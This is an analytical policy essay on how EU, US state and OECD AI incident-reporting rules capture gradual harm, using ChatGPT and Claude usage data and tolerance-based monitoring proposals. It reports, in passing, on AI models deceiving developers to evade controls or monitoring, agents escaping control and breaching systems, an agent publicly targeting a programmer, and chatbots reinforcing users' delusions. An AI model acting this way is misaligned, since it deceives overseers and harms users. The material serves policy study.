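EU lawmakers did not define "incident". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. A malfunction includes any failure to reach the performance that the provider, usually the company that developed the system, stated in its technical documentation. The Commission's examples include misclassifications, temporary downtime and "significant drops in accuracy". Accuracy can drop over many months, so the Commission does not limit the term to sudden failures. But a drop is reportable only if it leads to one of the four outcomes. The EU's medical device law is more explicit about decline, since it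 defines an incident to include any "deterioration in the characteristics or performance" of a device.

The Commission published the draft guidance in September 2025, after the Act's 2 August deadline, and asked for comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). It could interpret the Act differently in a final version, and courts can overrule either interpretation.

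### The but-for test

An incident or malfunction has to cause the harm. Under the draft guidance, it does so if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. Lawyers call this a but-for test. The cause can be indirect, as when a system misreads a medical scan and a doctor relies on the result.

When a system fails gradually, whether an incident caused a death depends on what counts as the incident. Suppose a system that ranks emergency calls wrongly marks 200 of 10,000 urgent calls as non-urgent in its first year. Three years later, it gets 260 wrong out of the same number. The decline caused 60 extra errors, but nobody can tell which 60, so the chance that it caused any particular one of the 260 errors is 23%. If the decline is the incident, no individual death passes a test that requires the incident to have probably caused it.

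If the incident is the wrong ranking of one call, the test is much easier to meet. A caller who died because the ambulance came late would probably have lived if the system had ranked the call correctly. The provider would then have to report that death, whether the system was getting worse or had always been that inaccurate. The Commission lists both misclassifications and drops in accuracy as examples, so the incident can be read as either the single wrong ranking or the decline. The rule can therefore cover a gradual failure through reports of individual deaths, provided that someone connects each death to the ranking.

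The draft also excludes harm from unexpected errors by users. If dispatchers had gradually stopped checking the rankings, the provider might argue that the error was theirs. The Commission's example of the misled doctor suggests that this argument would often fail, but the line between relying on a system and misusing it is unclear.

### Rights and widespread infringements

In the EU's rules, the clause on fundamental rights comes closest to covering a standing condition, meaning harm with no distinct start or end. The Commission would count only infringements that interfere significantly with rights "on a large scale". Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, and a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods.

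For these infringements, small harms have to be added together. One applicant's rejection is probably too little, but thousands of rejections over two years might qualify even if no single day stood out. The draft sets no number for "large scale". It also gives the example of a water utility whose software ranks pipe repairs using a variable that correlates with ethnicity, which delays safe water for some neighbourhoods. The Commission would treat this slow harm as reportable because it is discriminatory. This clause would not apply if the software delayed repairs equally in every neighbourhood.

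The Act also has a separate category, the "widespread infringement", in Article 3(61). It is an act or omission that breaks EU law protecting individuals' interests and meets one of two conditions:

- It has harmed, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people in at least two member states other than the one where it originated or where the company responsible is based.
- It has caused, causes or is likely to cause such harm, has common features, and occurs concurrently in at least three member states through the same operator.

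This definition fits continuing harm better than the definition of a serious incident, because likely harm is enough and the cause can be an omission. The condition about three states lets regulators add up harm across countries but not over time, since the European Commission interprets "concurrently" as "simultaneously". A harmful practice that moved from one country to the next each year would not meet the condition.

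The draft removes much of this breadth, because the Commission reads Article 73 as covering only those widespread infringements that are also serious incidents. The article's wording, a widespread infringement "or" a serious disruption of infrastructure, could also be read as two independent triggers. On the Commission's reading, an infringement that is only likely to cause harm would not qualify unless it also led to one of the four outcomes. One of these is a breach of rights law, so widespread discrimination could qualify without proof of further injury.

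### Who must notice, and when the clock starts

Article 73, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* reproduces in full, requires a provider to report immediately after establishing a causal link between its system and a serious incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider, or where applicable the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. This limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission expects an organisation that uses a system to inform the provider within 24 hours of identifying a serious incident.

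A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later, so uncertainty about the cause is not a good reason to wait. It must also investigate the incident. Before it has told the authorities, it may not change the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This matters for software because an update can erase evidence of how the earlier version behaved.

Counting the 15 days from awareness avoids having to date the beginning of a slow failure. EU lawmakers made a similar choice for droughts when they tied the Solidarity Fund's deadline to the first official action. But a drought eventually becomes obvious, while a small rise in an error rate may not. In the emergency call example, each dispatcher would see a few more late ambulances a year, and only someone who compared all the calls with their outcomes would see the increase. Without that comparison, the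 15 days might never begin.

Article 72 of the Act partly addresses this problem by requiring providers of high-risk systems to monitor the systems' performance continuously after sale, whether or not an incident has occurred. However, a provider that finds a decline has to report it under Article 73 only if it has led to one of the four outcomes. Article 72 leaves the details to each provider's monitoring plan, and the Commission must issue guidance on these plans by 2 September 2027.

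### When Article 73 takes effect

On paper, Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general date in *Article 113*, which sets the Act's timetable. A few days before that date, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. These sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and most of the duties on their providers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the general date has not changed.

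The reporting duty will probably have little practical effect until the postponed rules apply, because it binds only providers of high-risk systems and the rules that make a system high-risk do not yet apply. The explanatory text of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lends some support to this reading, since lawmakers wanted machinery rules modelled partly on Article 73 to start by 2 August 2028, in line with the postponed rules. However, the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the delay does not cover obligations outside Chapter III, so a cautious company might choose to report already.

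The Act covers high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed dates only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private lender's older credit-scoring system could therefore stay outside the reporting duty indefinitely if its design stayed the same, even if it became less accurate as the lender's customers changed.

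### The largest general-purpose models

The Act places a separate duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with "systemic risk". Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents. They report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone it.

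The definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) is written for AI systems, not the models inside them. The Commission refers model providers to its guidelines and to a voluntary code of practice that they can sign to help show compliance. Signatories have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. TNW adds that there is "no obvious reporting clock" when a model behaves in unintended ways without any concrete consequence.

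Under the code, companies can give approximate start and end dates for an incident when the exact ones are unclear, much as EM-DAT's staff can leave the day and month of a drought blank. Companies should also include related patterns from their monitoring in the report, such as data on near misses. These provisions add detail to the report of a serious incident, so a pattern of near misses does not by itself require a report.

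### California and New York

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most powerful models, requires reports of "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically. It has four categories:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
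- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

The best-known thresholds, in the definition of catastrophic risk, are more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage above $1 billion. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Suppose a model carried out separate attacks of this kind on 100 companies over two years and stole $20 million from each. The total would be $2 billion, twice the threshold, but no single attack would come near it. A state could argue that the attacks were one campaign and so one incident, as a government might argue that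 five failed rainy seasons were one drought.

The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion do not apply to every category. One injured person is enough if a developer has lost control of a model or someone has stolen it. The deception category requires no injury. Small deceptions of the developer every day for a year could qualify, because the wording does not require the deception to happen on a particular date. The category sensibly excludes deception during tests designed to elicit it, since developers would otherwise have to report every successful test.

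In practice, however, the category is narrow. Arnold and Llerena note that an incident must meet all the conditions at once, and that it may take an investigation to find out whether a model was deceptive or had become more dangerous. They argue that a law should not require this information before a report, because reports are meant to produce it. The condition about catastrophic risk also refers to harm from a single incident, so a model's concealment of slowly accumulating harm might not qualify.

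In both states, the developer's duty to report depends on it noticing the incident. California requires a report within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and also lets members of the public file reports. New York's limit is 72 hours, under a law that takes effect in January 2027. The bill that New York's legislature first passed was broader, because it also covered a critical failure of a developer's controls that injured no one, if the failure gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. The amended law uses California's definition instead.

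The reports contain little more than a date and a summary. California also requires the largest developers to send regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Developers must send these even if no incident has occurred, but the summaries don't cover small harms that add up.

### Definitions outside the law

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which one or more AI systems directly or indirectly lead to harm. "Series of events" would cover the 100 thefts. "Circumstance" may suit gradual harm even better, as "condition" did in the UN's 2009 definition of a hazard. The harms include damage to communities as well as individuals. The OECD uses a separate term, "AI hazard", for situations that could cause harm but have not yet.

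The European Commission tries to align its approach with the OECD's, but the main text of its draft guidance shortens the OECD's definition to "an event" and gives the full wording only in a footnote. The OECD can use a broader definition because it carries no reporting duty or deadline.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that editors compile mostly from news reports, counts any alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated, without requiring proof of the cause. Most of the legal definitions leave out near misses. Editors can group similar cases as variants of a known incident instead of creating a new entry each time the same system causes the same harm. But an entry normally begins with a published account of something that happened, and news outlets seldom report a gradual change such as an error rate rising from 2% to 2.6%.

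### The rules compared

| Definition | Must harm have occurred? | Must it trace to one incident? | Can small incidents be added together? | Who must notice? | When does the clock start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, serious incident (high-risk systems) | Yes, though a large-scale breach of rights law is enough | Yes, to an incident or malfunction, at least indirectly | For rights, yes. There is no such rule for deaths or injuries | The provider or the organisation using the system | On awareness: 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure |
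| EU, widespread infringement | Likely harm is enough, but the draft guidance also requires a serious incident | No, to an unlawful act or omission | Yes, across countries | The same | On awareness: 2 days |
| EU, largest general-purpose models | Usually, but a cybersecurity breach also counts | Yes | No rule in the Act | The provider | "Without undue delay"; the code sets limits in days |
| California and New York | In three of four categories | For the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds, yes | Not to reach those thresholds | The developer | On discovery: 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York |
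| OECD | Yes | No | Yes, as a "series of events" | Nobody | There is none |
| AI Incident Database | No, near harm counts | Usually | Editors can group similar cases | Anyone who submits a report | There is none |

The drafters had good reasons to base legal duties on incidents. In the EU, a company that fails to report one can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. To impose a fine fairly, a regulator has to show what the company should have reported and by when, which is fairly easy for a death on a known date. A duty to report gradual decline would need an agreed baseline and an agreed threshold for change, and neither yet exists for most AI systems. The Commission also warns that without a filter, authorities would receive many reports that need no action.

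These reasons support a high threshold better than they support requiring a single incident. A regulator could enforce a duty to report an error rate above a fixed level, just as the Department of Agriculture acts after eight weeks of severe drought. An index trigger like this would also make it easier to tell when the time limit for reporting began.

### Who actually reports

The wording of a law is poor evidence of which incidents are reported to regulators. Companies may miss harm that a broad definition covers because they don't look for it, or voluntarily report incidents that a narrow definition leaves out. Fischer and Presta write in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of its developer's control. GovAI, a research organisation, concludes in its September 2026 brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting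 Regimes* that the public has learned of recent incidents only from researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies whose systems AI agents had breached, even though several jurisdictions already required reports.

Regulators may not know much more than the public. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had happened and where the EU was affected. The Commission would have had little reason to ask if incident reports had given it a full count. Most of these incidents were also sudden, such as break-ins by AI agents, and the rules cover sudden incidents best.

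## Tests of AI incident rules on gradual harm

A 2026 test of reporting criteria on ten real cases supports the impression that incident rules work best for sudden failures. Testers could easily identify a cyberattack using the criteria. They could identify continuing harm only by treating many small cases as one, and the criteria were not useful for harm that never stops. The test was small and relied on judgement, so it is better evidence of how such criteria fail than of how often they do.

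### What gradual AI failure would look like

Researchers who worry about an AI catastrophe have usually pictured a sudden one, in which a very capable system seizes control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one. In the accumulative version, smaller harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs build up and interact, weakening markets, democratic institutions and social trust until a modest shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover.

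In Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, gradual harm makes society fragile until a shock causes it to collapse, much like usteq, the sudden collapse of thawed riverbanks in Alaska. Under an event-based rule, a company would report the shock but perhaps none of the earlier harm. Kasirzadeh doesn't say how much accumulated harm would be critical, and suggests that setting a threshold would take risk assessment, historical precedent, expert consensus and regular updating. Nobody could therefore write a reporting trigger based on the hypothesis yet.

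*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), describes a scenario that needs no sudden shock. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work and thought. If AI replaces that work, governments and companies will have less reason to look after people. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies, for example, would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to resist. In the end, people might be unable to influence what happens or even to meet their basic needs.

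Ordinary indicators could look healthy throughout a gradual harm. Kulveit and colleagues note that pay for work has stayed at around 60% of US economic output for over a century. If AI took over most work, output could grow quickly while that share fell towards zero. An official watching only growth would miss the decline, so growth would have severe basis risk as a measure of how well people were doing.

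*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes gradual loss of control as having no single defining event and no single AI system behind it. The UK AI Security Institute has measured a related decline. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

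The larger scenarios are arguments about the future, not observations. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques both Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's versions, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. This is a fair objection to the forecasts, but it matters less for incident rules. Some gradual harm may already be happening, and a rule that can't capture it now is unlikely to capture a larger version later.

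### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wanted to know whether reporting criteria pick out the incidents they should. They started with 27 possible criteria from AI laws and from reporting rules in fields such as health, finance and cybersecurity, and reduced them to eight. An assessor works through them roughly in this order:

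1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does a legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. Is it one of a few kinds that always need immediate attention, such as help with a chemical or biological weapon, theft of a model's weights, or loss of control?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents within a set period? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
5. What kind of harm did it do, and was the harm at least Level 4 ("severe") on a five-level scale?
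6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The three possible results are "escalate", which means countries need to coordinate a response, "alert", which means they should share information or offer support, and "discard", which means no international response is needed. A company might still have to report a discarded incident under national law.

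Researchers checked whether the criteria would have led to escalation in each of ten incidents and, if so, at which step and on what evidence. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected or whether the developer's data were available, to see which changes would alter the result.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers use Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate |
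| Users make sexualised images of real people with the chatbot Grok, without consent | Escalate |
| Researchers get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly targets a programmer who rejected its work | Alert |
| Police in India disrupt an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role is unconfirmed | Discard |
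| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn the authorities about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funds fake news made with AI | Escalate |
| Russian-linked websites plant propaganda in AI training data | Escalate |

The criteria worked best for severe incidents with a clear start and an identifiable role for AI. The hacking campaign led to escalation at the third step, before anyone had to assess its harm.

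The sexualised images and the psychological harm were harder to assess because each case was small. At the peak, Grok's users were making about 6,700 images an hour, but one image might score Level 2 or 3, which is too low to escalate. With psychological harm, nobody can say whether a particular user would have become ill without the chatbot. Gomez and colleagues see the same problem with the images, but it seems less serious there because Grok plainly made them. In both cases, the fourth step let the assessors combine the small harms, and the total passed the severity test.

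It is not entirely clear how the case passed. Gomez and colleagues report that neither case reached Level 4 in any one category when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions. Each scored Level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no rule for combining categories. The assessors seem to have relied partly on their own view, shared by regulators, that the total harm was severe, so a stricter assessor could have discarded both cases.

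Five of the ten incidents led to escalation, but this is not a detection rate, because Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents to cover different kinds of risk. The two Russian cases are also not fully independent, since they share a record in the AI Incident Database. Gomez and colleagues wrote the criteria they tested. They acknowledge that other assessors might judge the cases differently, and they recommend exercises with a wider range of participants.

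Both continuing harms in the test were already well known, one through researchers and the other partly through OpenAI's own figures. The test included nothing like the emergency-call system whose growing error rate nobody notices. It therefore shows only how assessors might classify gradual harm after someone has noticed it, which is probably easier than noticing it.

### Four reasons why rules miss harm

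Gomez and colleagues describe four design patterns that lead to missed harm. Their criticism of the EU's and California's laws rests on the laws' wording and on problems that arose with their own criteria, because they did not apply either law to the ten incidents.

- *Waiting for confirmed harm.* A developer may see someone steal a model's weights but have no way of seeing what the thief does with them. If the duty to report depends on an injury, the developer may never learn that it applies.
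- *Assessing each incident alone.* Many small harms with one cause can add up to a severe one, as the Grok images did.
- *Thresholds that nobody can apply in practice.* Before a company can report a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, it has to list the obligations, decide what would breach each one and find signs of a breach in its own data. California's limits of 50 casualties or $1 billion are easy to apply but high. A cyberattack that caused psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall below both.
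- *Rules built for events.* Some harm is a standing condition, and an event-based rule has nothing to attach to.

The second and fourth patterns matter most for gradual harm. The first and third also affect sudden incidents. A rule can miss the theft of a model's weights, for example, even though the theft is as distinct an event as an earthquake.

In their view, all four have the same explanation. A trigger depends on definitions, and definitions are useful only with the data to apply them. Scoring emotional dependence on a chatbot, for example, requires an agreed scale and access to conversations, so rewriting the trigger alone would achieve little. Legislators tend to write thresholds for harms that already have definitions, such as deaths and property damage, which leaves manipulation and psychological harm harder to detect.

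### Standing conditions

The standing conditions Gomez and colleagues have in mind are widespread, low-severity harms, such as psychological harm from chatbots, cumulative manipulation, and the gradual loss of reliable public information. The OECD's term "AI hazard" doesn't fit these harms because they are already happening.

A reporting requirement for gradual harm tends to apply either always or never. Suppose a law requires a report whenever more than 10,000 users in a week show signs of harm, and the true number is about 500,000. The company would have to send the same report every week, and regulators would soon stop reading it. If legislators raised the threshold to a million, the company would send no reports, even if the number rose to 900,000. Cross-border criteria have the same problem, because a chatbot available worldwide affects several countries all the time.

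Relief agencies face the same choice over chronic malnutrition in the Sahel, since an emergency declared every year would carry no information.

### What the usage data measure

Two AI companies have published figures on this kind of harm. Gomez and colleagues use both sets, but their summary merges some of the numbers, so the original figures are worth considering separately.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three estimates of the share of users in an average week who show signs of trouble:

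| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, at 800 million weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (a broader measure) | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The numbers of people come from The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. Gomez and colleagues say 0.07%, or about 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but that figure excludes the suicidal group, which is about twice as large.

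None of these figures measures how many people ChatGPT harmed. Any large population includes people who are psychotic or suicidal, and some of them will use a popular product. A better measure of ChatGPT's contribution is how often it responds badly to them. OpenAI estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model had cut undesirable responses in these areas by 65% to 80%. It used its own guidelines to decide which responses were undesirable, and the clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

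OpenAI also warns that its system wrongly flags some people and that future figures may not be comparable with these. When a condition is rare, small changes in the detector can look like real trends. Suppose 500 users in a million are in crisis, and a detector finds 400 of them but wrongly flags 300 others. The measured rate is 0.07%. If engineers cut the wrong flags to 100, the measured rate falls by more than a quarter, to 0.05%, even though the number of users in crisis hasn't changed.

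The second set of figures comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The researchers used a Claude model to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for the potential to disempower users by distorting their beliefs, replacing their moral judgements or taking over their personal decisions. The most common severe kind was distorted beliefs, as when the chatbot confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day.

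In 0.048% of conversations there were signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% that a user had acted in a way they regretted. These rates of actual harm are probably too low, because users often don't return to say what happened. The potential for harm was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. An average across all conversations would therefore fall if programmers used Claude more, even if people seeking relationship advice were no better off.

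The December sample covers only eight days, so it can't show a trend. Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, Sharma and colleagues had to look further back using more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. In this set, moderate or severe potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025, though the rate stayed below 10%.

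The rise may not reflect a change in Claude, because people choose whether to rate a conversation and the kind of people who do so may have changed. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations (5%) are worrying. If Claude improves and 300 people no longer complain about simple mistakes, the same 50 make up 7% of the remaining 700. Sharma and colleagues did find a rise within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't explain all of it. They could not say how much was due to new models, new users or greater openness. The data are consistent with gradual harm that grew for a year, but they don't establish it.

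### Four proposed repairs

Other fields already have rules for harm that accumulates or has not yet happened, and each has a rough counterpart among disaster practices.

| Repair | Existing model | Closest disaster practice | Gradual harm it would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up related incidents | EU rules for banks' computer failures | A single declaration for more than three years of COVID-19 | Harm that nobody records |
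| Notify before harm | World Health Organization rules on epidemics | Aid released on a forecast | Harm with no distinct warning sign |
| Look for patterns in many reports | US monitoring of vaccine side effects | Excess mortality estimates | Harm that is spread evenly, or that people don't notice |
| Tolerance-based monitoring | Banks' limits on fraud losses | Drought designation after eight weeks of severe drought | Harm that stays constant |

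#### Adding up related incidents

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to combine computer failures that share a root cause and compare the total with fixed limits, such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or €100,000 in losses. With a similar rule, California could treat a model's 100 thefts of $20 million each as one $2 billion incident. The testers' fourth step follows the same idea.

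Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, explain why a shared root cause may be hard to find. In Germany, petrol stations' pricing algorithms began reacting to one another and prices rose, although no one had agreed to raise them and no system had failed. Fernández Ashman and colleagues argue that the European Commission's draft guidance assumes a single system and a single occurrence. That is somewhat too sweeping, since the draft would count large-scale discrimination that builds up over time, but it does describe how the draft treats most other harm. Small harms can also be added up only if someone reports them, and a driver who pays two cents more per litre doesn't file a report.

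#### Notifying before harm

The World Health Organization's rules require countries to report any case of smallpox, even if nobody has died, because waiting for deaths would waste time needed to stop an outbreak. Gomez and colleagues would apply the same logic to AI when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is otherwise likely, and no one organisation can see both the danger and its results.

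This repair suits stolen model weights and AI help with weapons much better than it suits gradual harm. A doctor can recognise one case of smallpox as a distinct event, but gradual dependence on chatbots has no equivalent first case. It would usually fail the test of urgency as well, because the time to act is long.

#### Finding patterns in many reports

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that fixing incidents one at a time is not enough, because some experiences can be understood only alongside others. A borrower can't tell from one rejection whether the lender's software discriminates.

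*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for identifying groups that are harmed disproportionately. It compares each group's share of complaints with its share of users. If a group makes up 10% of users and 17.5% of complaints, its ratio is 1.75. The group might simply complain more readily, so the test needs an assumption about reporting rates. If its members are at most 1.25 times as likely as the average user to report a given harm, their true risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. The test updates with every new report, and its threshold is set to limit false alarms from repeatedly checking many groups.

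Dai and colleagues tried their test on past reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The test picked out men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the method and on how large a ratio they required. With the reports in their original order, it would have raised the alarm between 22 February and 20 April 2021. This is a good result, though they knew from earlier case studies to look for myocarditis.

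Like an excess mortality estimate, the test can detect harm without identifying which people were harmed. But it can detect harm only when some groups are affected more than others. If a chatbot update doubled the harm to everyone, complaints might rise from 1,000 to 2,000 while each group's share stayed the same, and the test would miss the increase.

People also have to realise that something is wrong before they can complain. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Ratings were also above average for conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs, but lower when users showed signs of regret. Complaints would therefore reveal harm that users regret, but not false beliefs they still hold.

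AI incident reporting systems could collect reports from people other than users. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* gives the example of pesticides, which harm both farm workers and distant consumers. In the United States, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, hospitals and most state governments contribute reports of pesticide harms. A psychiatrist or family member could similarly report a harm that a chatbot user doesn't recognise.

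#### Tolerance-based monitoring

Banks expect some fraud every day, so they don't treat each case as an emergency. They monitor total losses and raise an alarm when losses exceed an agreed level. Gomez and colleagues propose the same approach for standing conditions. The trigger would be an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm, because a trigger based on the existence of harm would always fire.

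Under one proposal, companies and regulators would first agree on categories, then measure them continuously, and only then set the levels that require a report. The order matters because OpenAI's "psychosis or mania" and Anthropic's "disempowerment potential" are overlapping but different categories, and each company published a one-off study rather than a continuous series.

The US fast track for drought works in much the same way, with weekly measurements and a fixed threshold. Kenya's drought phases would also be a useful model, because an AI regulator could ask for an explanation at the first phase and require changes to a product only at a higher one.

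### Harm that grows 3% a month

The choice of baseline can decide whether a tolerance works. Suppose a company finds 100 harmful conversations per million in the first month, and the rate then grows by 3% a month. Two regulators each set an alarm at 1.5 times normal, but one defines normal as the rate a year earlier and the other as the rate in the first month. The first regulator's alarm never goes off, because the rate is always about 1.43 times what it was a year earlier. The second regulator's alarm goes off after 14 months of growth.

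| Months since the start | Harmful conversations per million | Compared with a year earlier | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | No figure | 1.00 |
| 12 | 143 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 14 | 151 | 1.43 | 1.51 |
| 24 | 203 | 1.43 | 2.03 |
| 36 | 290 | 1.43 | 2.90 |

When harm grows by 3% a month, its rate is always about 1.43 times (1.03¹²) what it was 12 months earlier, so the alarm that uses the previous year as its baseline never fires, even when harm has nearly tripled. The alarm with the fixed baseline fires in month 14. The moving alarm would fire only if harm grew by about 3.5% a month or more.

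A fixed baseline has its own weakness, since the alarm would stay on after month 14. A regulator could deal with this by setting further levels, each 1.5 times the last. At the same growth rate, the next two alarms would go off in months 28 and 42, each marking a further 50% rise.

Neither alarm would go off if harm stayed at 100 per million, however serious it was. A regulator also needs an absolute limit to catch such harm. The Bank of England's rules on operational resilience include something similar, requiring firms to state the point at which disruption becomes intolerable, whatever last year's level was.

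### Objections to tolerance-based monitoring

The most basic difficulty is that gradual harm has no agreed measure. The unit alone can change the result. OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania is seven times higher as a share of weekly users than as a share of messages, and Sharma and colleagues counted conversations instead. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the question of how to count harm from one model that is spread across many people or products, which comes before setting any threshold. It also quotes one public repository's definition of an AI incident, which begins "a sudden known or unknown event" and so would exclude gradual harm.

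Another problem is that developers, who can see the conversations, have the least incentive to report what they find. A company that looks harder will find more harm and appear worse than one that doesn't look, much as a government's disaster record worsens when it starts counting heat deaths. Gomez and colleagues see this as an argument for mandatory reporting. Regulators would also have to require companies to keep the right records, since Anthropic's researchers could not reconstruct a year of ordinary use. Keeping monthly totals instead of the conversations would reduce the privacy problem but make it impossible to recount old months with a better detector.

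Even full access to developers' data would leave gaps. According to Gomez and colleagues, investigators uncovered the Russian influence campaigns through intelligence work, journalism and independent audits, not through data from AI systems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. For some harms, an outside measure such as petrol prices or labour's share of output might be better than any data a developer holds. But because petrol prices, for example, rise for many reasons, someone would still have to show that AI caused the change.

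False alarms are a more manageable problem, and their seriousness depends on the number of cases. If the normal level is 100 cases a month, chance alone will almost never produce 150. If it is four, chance will produce six or more in about one month in five. Requiring three such months in a row would cut false alarms to about 1% of three-month periods but delay the alarm by two months. The Department of Agriculture accepts a similar delay when it waits eight weeks before designating a county in severe drought. When there are many cases, a regulator can also set a lower threshold. The emergency-call system's errors rose from 200 to 260 in 10,000 calls, which is only 1.3 times the original level but far more than chance would explain. An alarm set at 1.2 times the original level would have caught this increase, while one set at 1.5 times would have missed it.

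Broad reporting rules can also overwhelm regulators. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) recommend that mandatory reporting begin with a narrow set of severe events, leaving less severe harm to voluntary reports. They acknowledge that voluntary systems suffer from under-reporting. Their advice is sensible for individual incidents, but it would give gradual harm the lowest priority. Tolerance-based monitoring may be less of a burden than they fear, because one alarm about a rising rate would replace thousands of reports about separate conversations.

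Baselines are the hardest problem to solve through better design because someone has to decide what counts as normal. If regulators start monitoring only after a harm has become common, the harm will count as acceptable even under a fixed baseline. If each company sets its own baseline, the one with the worst record will have the most generous limit. Revising the baseline every year could repeat the mistake in the 3% example, but never revising it may mean comparing a new product with one that no longer exists. A heat trigger based on local norms has a similar weakness, since Arizona's deadly summers count as normal.
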